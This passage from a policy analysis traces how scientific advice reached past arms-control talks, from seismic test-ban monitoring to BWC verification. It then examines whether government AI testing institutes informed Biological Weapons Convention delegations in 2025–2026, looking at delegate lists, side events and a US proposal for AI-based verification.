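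ACDA's last years are the closest thing to a trial of moving technical staff into a foreign ministry. The staff ended up closer to the diplomats, but within about a decade they were fewer and had less influence. Anyone proposing to move AI testers into the State Department would need to explain how the testers' careers would turn out better.

### Seismologists who outlasted a deadlock

The most successful case began with modest aims. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts, in which government-appointed seismologists would work out how countries could exchange seismic data. Unlike the experts of 1958, the group was protected from having to judge whether the resulting network would be good enough to police a test ban, because its mandate left that political question to governments.

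The group's first report, in 1978, described a worldwide network of about 50 stations, with international centres to combine their readings. The members tested the idea in a two-month trial in 1984, when dozens of countries sent one another short summaries of what their instruments had recorded. In a second trial in 1991, they exchanged the full recordings, which let seismologists elsewhere check the analysis themselves. A third trial began in January 1995 and was still running when diplomats finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996.

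The design for that last trial had about 20 arrays (clusters of instruments) and 30 single stations. It was sparser than the network governments had discussed in 1960, but Richards and Zavales report that designers expected it to detect much weaker events. The treaty's network follows the group's design closely, with 50 main seismic stations and 120 supporting ones. Diplomats also needed sensors for sound waves and radioactive particles, which the group hadn't covered, but they didn't have to argue from scratch about whether seismic monitoring worked. In October 2006 the network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, an explosion of about a kiloton or less.

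The members worked for research institutes and defence laboratories in their own countries, and many came back year after year. Ola Dahlman, a seismologist at Sweden's defence research institute, chaired the group from 1982 until the treaty was ready. Some members also advised their national delegations, so when serious negotiations began in 1994 the delegations already knew whom to ask.

The seismologists kept working after talks on a comprehensive ban broke down in 1980, so a design they had tested repeatedly was available when governments finally wanted one. The end of the Cold War revived the talks, not the seismologists' work, and a sceptic in 1985 could reasonably have called that work a waste of time. The case is still the best historical support for the claim that it is worth preparing advice for a deadlocked treaty, although governments had to pay for nearly 20 years of preparation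 before they used it.

### VEREX and the limits of expert agreement

At the time of the BWC's 1991 review conference, members wanted to know whether anyone could check that states were obeying the treaty, which the United States in particular doubted. After the conference, they set up their own group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993, under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth.

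The group examined 21 measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as studying scientific publications, comparing trade data, collecting declarations and using satellites. Others required a visit, such as interviewing staff, looking for key equipment, auditing records, taking samples and monitoring a site continuously. For each measure, the experts considered what it could detect, whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how far it would expose commercial or military secrets.

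The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations, such as declarations backed by inspections, could be useful "to varying degrees" in building confidence that members were complying. Every government could accept that wording. Supporters of verification took it as permission to start negotiating, while doubters noted that the experts hadn't said anyone could reliably catch a cheat. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, but biological cheating is very hard to detect because a fermenter making anthrax looks much like one making vaccine.

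A special conference in 1994 considered VEREX's findings and set up negotiations on a binding protocol, which used many of the measures VEREX had studied. In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would put biodefence and business secrets at risk. Graham writes that the United States "destroyed" the effort.

VEREX had closed nearly eight years earlier, so no standing group of experts could test new methods or answer these objections with fresh evidence. Such a group might not have changed the outcome, because the Bush administration objected to the whole approach. Still, VEREX had produced a written assessment, while the seismologists could show governments a working network. BWC members are now negotiating a permanent advisory body.

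### Weapons laboratories as advisers

Britain has mostly taken its technical advice from the people who know the weapons best. Its scientists at the 1958 conference all held official posts connected with the Atomic Energy Authority, which then ran the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. They brought little data of their own, according to Jacobson and Stein, and owed their influence to their competence and reputation. One example of that influence was Penney's compromise on the number of stations.

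Aldermaston later kept a small group of seismologists at Blacknest, a few miles away, who studied how to tell explosions from earthquakes and published much of their work. Peter Marshall, one of the group, worked with the Group of Scientific Experts and then advised the British delegation in the final test-ban negotiations. He helped design the network for detecting nuclear tests while employed by a nuclear weapons laboratory.

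Porton Down, the chemical and biological defence laboratory, has played a similar role. In January 1991 David Kelly, its head of microbiology, went with a British and American team to inspect Soviet biological sites, and could judge from the equipment and the scientists' answers whether the official explanations made sense. Britain also ran a practice inspection of a pharmaceutical pilot plant and reported the results to VEREX in 1993. Such a trial gives negotiators good evidence because they can tell other delegations what happened when inspectors entered a factory.

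Weapons laboratories may give self-interested advice on a test ban, since it would end part of their work. John Foster, the director of Livermore, urged the US Senate to reject the 1963 test ban treaty, while Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it on condition that underground testing continued vigorously. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set the same condition for their support and also asked for well-funded laboratories, and Kennedy agreed.

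Jacobson and Stein were uneasy that the only agencies able to do serious research on monitoring were also responsible for weapons. The Commerce Department's duty to promote American AI creates a similar difficulty today. Publishing technical work may partly remedy this, as it did for the Blacknest seismologists, whose published findings could be checked by scientists in other countries against their own recordings.

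### What helped advice get through

In these cases, the scientists' employer explains little about whether their findings reached negotiations. University physicists, bomb designers and civil servants all succeeded in getting theirs in. The 1958 experts sat at the negotiating table, but their report was out of date within months. Press was inside the delegation in Moscow in 1963 but had nobody to talk to. The Group of Scientific Experts produced lasting work, though it spent most of its life outside the formal negotiations.

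Giving the scientists a precise question helped a great deal. Once the experts of 1958 had settled on five kilotons as the smallest explosion to identify reliably, they could estimate how many stations that required and how many events inspectors would have to visit. Keeping the same people for years also helped. Shared data mattered too, although rivals at the 1959 meeting looked at the same numbers and still disagreed.

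In 1966 Jacobson and Stein proposed a national scientific institute that would let researchers follow their own interests and lend them to other agencies for short periods. Supporters of a formal channel want something close to this now. Jacobson and Stein saw that the State Department needed scientists, but that good scientists who stayed there would soon fall behind in their fields. They suggested the government could build the institute by expanding the Bureau of Standards, which is now NIST, the home of the US center.

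Jacobson and Stein didn't think it was enough that diplomats could call another agency's scientists. People absorb the priorities of the place where they work, so an adviser from a weapons department and one from a standards bureau may answer the same question differently. Jacobson and Stein wanted senior officials to hear scientists who disagreed debate each other. That would be useful for AI, where three chemistry experts could study the same model and only one rate its help at zero. A brief that gave only the average of their opinions would hide this disagreement, which is what a negotiator most needs to know about.

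They also blamed the diplomats. Some scientists they interviewed had found that career diplomats cared about negotiating technique and saw the technical substance as secondary, or even as an obstacle to agreement. A liaison officer from an AI institute might find the same.

### Where AI testing differs

In all the nuclear cases, governments owned the bombs. When American seismologists needed more data in 1958, their government could set off another explosion. An AI institute has to ask a company for its model, and the company may object to sharing the results with foreign scientists. The nuclear powers kept secrets too, and in 1958 neither side would reveal how well its detection system worked. But seismic waves cross borders, so a Swedish seismologist could check a claim about a test in Nevada. No outsider can check a claim about an unreleased model without the company's permission. Models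 that anyone can download are the nearest equivalent, because Chinese, British and Indian testers could all run the same experiment on the same copy. A joint group on AI and biology would be sensible to start with those.

AI also changes much faster. The Group of Scientific Experts had almost 20 years, during which its instruments improved but earthquakes and explosions stayed the same. A study of how much a model helps novices may take months, and companies may have released a better model by the time a delegation reads it. The 1958 experts had a mild version of this problem and handled it badly, because the Soviets took their report as settled and saw each correction as a political manoeuvre. Any technical paper on AI for a treaty meeting should therefore include its date, the names of the models tested, and an expected revision date. Agreement on methods would probably last longer than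 agreement on results. If governments agreed on how to choose the comparison group in an uplift study, they could repeat the study on each new generation of models.

The hardest difference to overcome is that no weapons treaty covers the thing the AI institutes test. Seismologists measured explosions, which the treaty was going to ban. The BWC bans biological weapons and doesn't mention AI models, so a delegation can't work out how many inspectors to ask for or which clause to change from a finding that a model gives novices 15 percentage points of uplift. The finding might support stricter national rules under Article IV, or a request that the advisory body study AI, but somebody has to make that connection first. BWC delegations haven't yet agreed on what they want to ask about AI, whereas governments in 1958 knew they wanted a way to detect secret tests, even though they left the scientists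 to decide how small a test it had to catch.

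## Whose knowledge of AI reached treaty meetings?

Delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) heard a good deal about AI in 2025 and 2026 from American officials, AI companies, think tanks and an official of the EU's AI Office. But two participant lists from 2025 name nobody as a member of the American or British institute. Neither do the programmes of side events at the 2026 sessions, which are talks that governments and other groups hold in the breaks between formal meetings.

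### Who sat in the delegations

Governments register their delegates by name and post, and the UN publishes the lists. The table counts the American and British entries for two meetings in Geneva. The August figures come from the UN list for the working group's sixth session, and the December figures come from a provisional list for the annual meeting, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025).

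| Delegates from | August 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department | 8 | 10 |
| US Defense Department (listed as War in December) | 1 | 3 |
| US Energy Department | 1 | 2 |
| US Department of Health and Human Services | 1 | 2 |
| US Commerce Department, including the AI center | 0 | 0 |
| US total | 11 | 17 |
| UK joint arms-control unit | 6 | 4 |
| UK Foreign Office and Geneva mission | 5 | 7 |
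| UK Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | 3 | 1 |
| UK science department, including AISI | 0 | 0 |
| UK total | 14 | 12 |

An AI tester would have had more reason than usual to attend in August, because the agenda set aside two days for science and technology. But CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that the discussion ran out of speakers by lunchtime on the second day. Attendance had also fallen because many diplomats had gone to help colleagues negotiate a plastics treaty. Some delegates wanted the text to be "technology-agnostic", since wording about a particular technology would soon be out of date. The BWC itself is a good precedent for this approach, but it leaves an AI specialist with little to draft.

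Lack of space doesn't explain the Commerce Department's absence. The State Department may still follow some of its old policy of keeping delegations small, but the December delegation had 17 people, including two lawyers and a special assistant. The State Department evidently thinks health and energy officials are useful at BWC meetings. It either doesn't think AI testers would be useful or has never considered them.

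Jonathan Forman, a science and technology adviser from the Energy Department, is on both lists. The August list places Forman at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belongs to TRAINS, the task force through which the US center and weapons specialists test models together. So a laboratory involved in AI testing had someone in the delegation at both meetings. This is the best public evidence of a possible route from the center's tests to Geneva, but it doesn't show that Forman had seen any results. The laboratory employs thousands of people, and Forman was an obvious choice for reasons unrelated to AI, having been a science policy adviser at the OPCW.

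AISI's knowledge could also have reached Britain's delegation, most likely through Dstl, which ministers had named as a partner for AISI six months before the August meeting. Three of Britain's delegates in August came from Dstl, and one of them returned in December. The closest thing to a representative of the science department was Nicole Wheeler of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder that the department sponsored. She attended in August with the delegation of NTI, the non-profit, rather than Britain's.

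Governments can include people from science and standards bodies in their BWC delegations. A senior official from Kenya's science department led its December delegation, which included a manager from the Kenya Bureau of Standards. South Africa sent officials from its trade department, and Poland sent an export-control expert from its economic ministry. None of these people has AI in their job title. Singapore came closer, with two defence officials who work on "International Security & Emerging Technologies". All seven of Japan's August delegates came from its foreign ministry or its disarmament mission, although the foreign ministry has a seat on the council around Japan's AI institute.

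Participant lists don't show who wrote a delegation's brief or who answered its questions by telephone. A scientist on loan from an AI institute might be listed under the State Department. The UN later corrected the August list and replaced the December one with a final version, so a few entries may differ. Two meetings are also a small sample, and neither was in The Hague, where delegates would have more use for chemistry results. The participant lists for February and August 2026, which could be used to extend the count, are in CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group plus associated Meetings of States Parties*.

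### Trump's plan to verify the treaty with AI

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised people who follow the BWC, because the United States had rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been wary of verification since.

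The fullest account of what came of it is The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by Jean Pascal Zanders, a researcher who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years. Zanders went to the August 2025 session as an adviser to the EU, so he was not a complete outsider. He doesn't seem hostile to American work on the treaty in general, since he spoke at an American side event a year later.

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and introduced it by blaming reckless experiments abroad for the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither the White House nor the State Department released a plan. Zanders repeats an unconfirmed rumour that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, pushed for the passage late in the drafting. If true, this would help explain why the arms-control officials had no paper ready.

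In early December, American diplomats in Geneva briefed several governments on the idea. One attendee thought it could keep everyone busy for a couple of years but had no substance.

The main presentation was a lunchtime side event on 15 December. On the official flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the first question for discussion was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for arms control, spoke first, followed by officials from the departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy. According to Zanders, DiNanno suggested using AI to:

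- improve the yearly reports that members are supposed to file, and help officials to complete them
- flag research that might be a cause for concern
- help governments to monitor supply chains, notice a biological attack early and find out who was behind it
- screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that criminals can't buy the ingredients of a pathogen

Most of these would help a government carry out the treaty at home. DiNanno said that AI could also "possibly support eventual verification measures". He returned to verification at the end of his speech and called for new thinking, but didn't mention AI there.

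The other officials discussed threat modelling, real-time tracking of outbreaks, the design of drugs and vaccines, and standards for AI. NIST, a Commerce Department agency, specialises in such standards, but Zanders mentions nobody from the department. The Energy Department's science adviser, presumably Forman, seems to have given the most cautious talk, warning that new AI tools will keep appearing and that somebody has to make sure they stay reliable and use good data.

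An audience member from a non-governmental organisation asked how officials would prepare AI for verification, make sure it worked, and stop states from losing confidence in it. Zanders reports that the panel sidestepped these questions.

Zanders thought the event had plenty about AI, mostly at a beginner's level, and hardly anything about verification. This seems fair, because the Americans gave delegates no paper to assess, though a beginner's talk may have suited many of the diplomats. He also asked why such a senior official was speaking at a side event, when John Bolton in 2001 and Hillary Clinton in 2011 had addressed BWC members from the American delegation's seats. That complaint is weaker, because Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting, which lasted only one day, and DiNanno might not have had a chance to give a formal speech. However, the Americans had announced the side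 event before the meeting opened.

There seems to be no published American reply to Zanders. But DiNanno told the Senate in 2026 that his officials were trying to put the president's idea into practice soon, so the administration hadn't dropped it.

### Checking on states and testing models

The December event mainly covered how AI could help carry out the treaty, whereas the AI institutes' weapons-related tests concern the dangers of AI.

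A verification tool would compare a state's declarations with other evidence, such as scientific papers, trade records and satellite pictures. VEREX, a group of government experts, studied similar sources in the 1990s. The tool's builders would need help from intelligence agencies and defence laboratories, which know best what a secret weapons programme looks like, and from the health department, which knows what ordinary vaccine research looks like. The departments on DiNanno's panel were therefore a sensible choice for this purpose.

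False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 laboratories, ten of which are hiding weapons work, and flags 90% of those ten and 1% of the rest. It would raise nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be wrong. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about ten false alarms alongside the nine correct ones. In practice, nobody could be sure of either rate, because there are too few confirmed biological weapons programmes to test a tool on. A government that was cheating could also feed the tool misleading data.

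The Commerce Department could help with this part. NIST has years of experience measuring how often face-recognition programs make mistakes, and a false match between two faces is much the same kind of error as a false accusation against a laboratory. The questions the panel sidestepped in December are closer to NIST's ordinary work than to the US center's weapons tests. A study of how much a chatbot helps a novice grow a virus wouldn't show whether AI can spot a hidden fermenter.

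SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found in March that nobody had yet tried even the simplest of DiNanno's suggestions, which was to use AI tools to support reporting under the BWC. It reported more interest in export controls, where AI could help companies classify products and check who is buying them. AI might well lead more governments to file their yearly BWC reports, which 76 of the 189 members hadn't done for 2024. But more reports wouldn't amount to verification, because governments broadly agree that the forms aren't detailed enough to show whether a state is obeying the treaty (CBW Events).

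A delegate worried about the dangers of AI needs to know whether this year's models let more people try to build a weapon, and what states should require of AI companies. The institutes have evidence on both. American diplomats may be more comfortable discussing AI as a useful tool, because that is less likely to lead anyone to propose rules for American companies. A State Department official who sees a full programme of American events on AI may wrongly assume that somebody has covered the dangers too.

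### Who spoke about AI in 2026

The BWC working group met in February and August 2026. The table lists the main events on AI around those sessions, and two from 2025 for comparison. One of the 2025 events was a discussion NTI (2025) organised on the risks of combining AI and biology.

| Date | Organiser | Who spoke | Tool or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2025 | NTI | Not listed in the announcement | Danger |
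| 15 December 2025 | United States | State, War, Health and Energy departments | Mostly tool |
| 5 February 2026 | UNIDIR and the BWC's support unit | EU AI Office, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute, University of Cambridge | Not clear from the programme |
| 12 February 2026 | US State Department | Unnamed industry experts | Both |
| 17 August 2026 | UNODA and AI Safety Asia | Staff of both organisations and the support unit | Danger |
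| 19 August 2026 | United States and Germany | Six people, listed without employers | Tool |
| 20 August 2026 | Simon Institute | OpenAI, Anthropic, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Johns Hopkins University | Danger |

The Americans kept holding events on AI, but the titles stopped mentioning verification. According to UNODA's programme, the State Department's February panel, "BWC Industry and AI", was to discuss both using AI to improve the treaty and managing the biological risks that AI creates. This is the clearest sign that the department wanted delegates to hear about AI as a danger. The speakers came from industry, and the announcement doesn't mention the government's own testers.

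In August the United States and Germany held an event called "Strengthening BWC Implementation with AI Tools". Their description in UNODA's programme says some uses will be practical soon, while others must wait until the models are "more mature" and more data is available. That is a much smaller claim than Trump's, and easier to believe. Germany's involvement suggests that at least one ally thought the work worthwhile. One of the speakers, Gunnar Jeremias, is listed elsewhere in the programme as a researcher at the University of Hamburg. The programme doesn't give the other speakers' employers, so they might include somebody from the US center.

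The formal negotiations were making separate progress on verification. The draft report would set up a new group open to all members to discuss compliance and verification. On the first day in August, American delegates raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events, and India proposed that any verification arrangement be "equal and non-discriminatory". By the end of the week, delegates had agreed on almost all of the list of subjects the group might discuss.

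If the United States proposes a real AI system, it will presumably have to defend the system in that group. India's condition could be difficult to meet. A tool trained mostly on published research and digital trade records would have far more data on some countries than on others, and a country with sparse records might look suspicious just because its customs offices have few computers. A delegation would need people who can test for this bias, and the American delegations of 2025 don't seem to have included any.

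The most direct briefing on the dangers came from AI companies. On 20 August the Simon Institute, a think tank on long-term governance, brought staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory to Geneva, along with Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University. They were due to tell BWC members what today's models can and can't do that is relevant to biological risk, how fast this is changing, and what the limits of the evidence are. Supporters of a formal channel would like AI safety institutes to provide something very similar.

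The companies know their own models better than anyone, and hearing American and Chinese developers together should have made the briefing harder to dismiss as one side's propaganda. But companies choose which results to present, and delegates had 45 minutes for four speakers and a discussion. A tester from AISI could have added pooled results from many companies' models and said where AISI's findings differed from the companies'.

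The Shanghai laboratory also belongs to the association that serves as China's AI safety institute, so China's institute had a member on the panel, while the American and British institutes had none.

The EU has come closest to doing what the institutes could do in Geneva. Friederike Grosse-Holz, from the safety unit of the EU's AI Office, spoke at UNIDIR's online briefing in February. The Office is part of a civilian body and the EU is not a member of the BWC, but its staff could still speak to BWC diplomats without anyone changing a rule or giving up a seat on a delegation. However, diplomats don't have to attend such briefings, and a single talk doesn't give them a contact for questions about AI that come up months later.

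On 17 August UNODA and AI Safety Asia tried a more basic approach, a simulation in which teams of diplomats had to deal with an outbreak in an age of advanced AI. Participants needed no technical background. Negotiators won't learn from such an exercise how much uplift the newest model gives, but they may come to see why the figure matters. Any institute that plans to send papers to Geneva should probably want its readers to have done a similar exercise.

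### Working papers

A government can submit a working paper to explain its views on AI to the other members in more detail, but few seem to have done so. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group* catalogues the group's documents, and none of its 50 most recent entries, dated December 2024 to February 2026, has AI in the title.

Governments did write papers in that period. The EU submitted eight in December 2024, on subjects such as verification, national implementation and the review of scientific developments. The United States proposed a possible structure for an organisation to carry out the treaty. Russia and Chile wrote about how members should follow science and technology, and Australia described its health projects in the Indo-Pacific. For the August 2026 session, the CBW Events catalogue lists only one working paper, Iran's, on attacks against medical and biological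 facilities. Eleven months after Trump's speech, the United States had apparently not given the working group a paper on an AI verification system.

The catalogue is incomplete, so it could be missing a paper on AI, and titles are a poor guide to what the listed papers cite. The EU's three pages on scientific developments could easily discuss AI, and they might cite an institute's tests. But the EU had little to cite when it wrote them. The American institute had published its evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet only a month earlier, and AISI's report on two years of chemistry and biology tests came out a year later. Papers for the 2027 review conference will be a better test of whether governments cite this work, because those writing about AI and biological weapons can now draw on several public studies.

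The lack of papers probably has more to do with the negotiation than with the AI institutes. Since August 2025 the working group has been negotiating the wording of one long report. A paper on AI would have had no obvious place in those talks, particularly when some delegates were trying to keep the names of technologies out of the text.

### The Hague and New York

Delegates to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) don't depend so heavily on their own governments for science. The OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The OPCW's Director-General appoints them from governments' nominees and can also set up temporary working groups that include outside specialists. One of those groups, the one Ambassador Shampaine praised when speaking for the United States in The Hague, studies AI.

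The working group gives the institutes a way to reach treaty members in The Hague that the BWC doesn't yet offer. A chemist from the US center could take part in the group, or send it the DualChem results, without waiting for the State Department to mention them in a brief. The group's advice goes to the board and the Director-General, and from there to all the members, whereas a national brief informs only one delegation. The main limitation would be secrecy, because an institute couldn't share a company's unpublished results without the company's consent.

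BWC diplomats have had some chance to learn from this arrangement. According to UNODA, Andrea Leisewitz, from the OPCW's board, spoke in August 2026 at an event for delegates designing the BWC's own advisory mechanism.

The UN Security Council also discussed AI, on 24 September 2025, the day after Trump's speech to the General Assembly. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, spoke for the United States. NIST lists his office among the agencies the US center coordinates with, so his staff could have asked the center's testers directly for their latest findings. Arms-control officials have no such published link. But the Council was discussing AI in general, so speakers did not need detailed evidence on pathogens. If a state asked the Council to investigate a biological weapons programme that had used AI, American diplomats would need that evidence quickly and would probably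 turn first to the intelligence agencies and the weapons laboratories.
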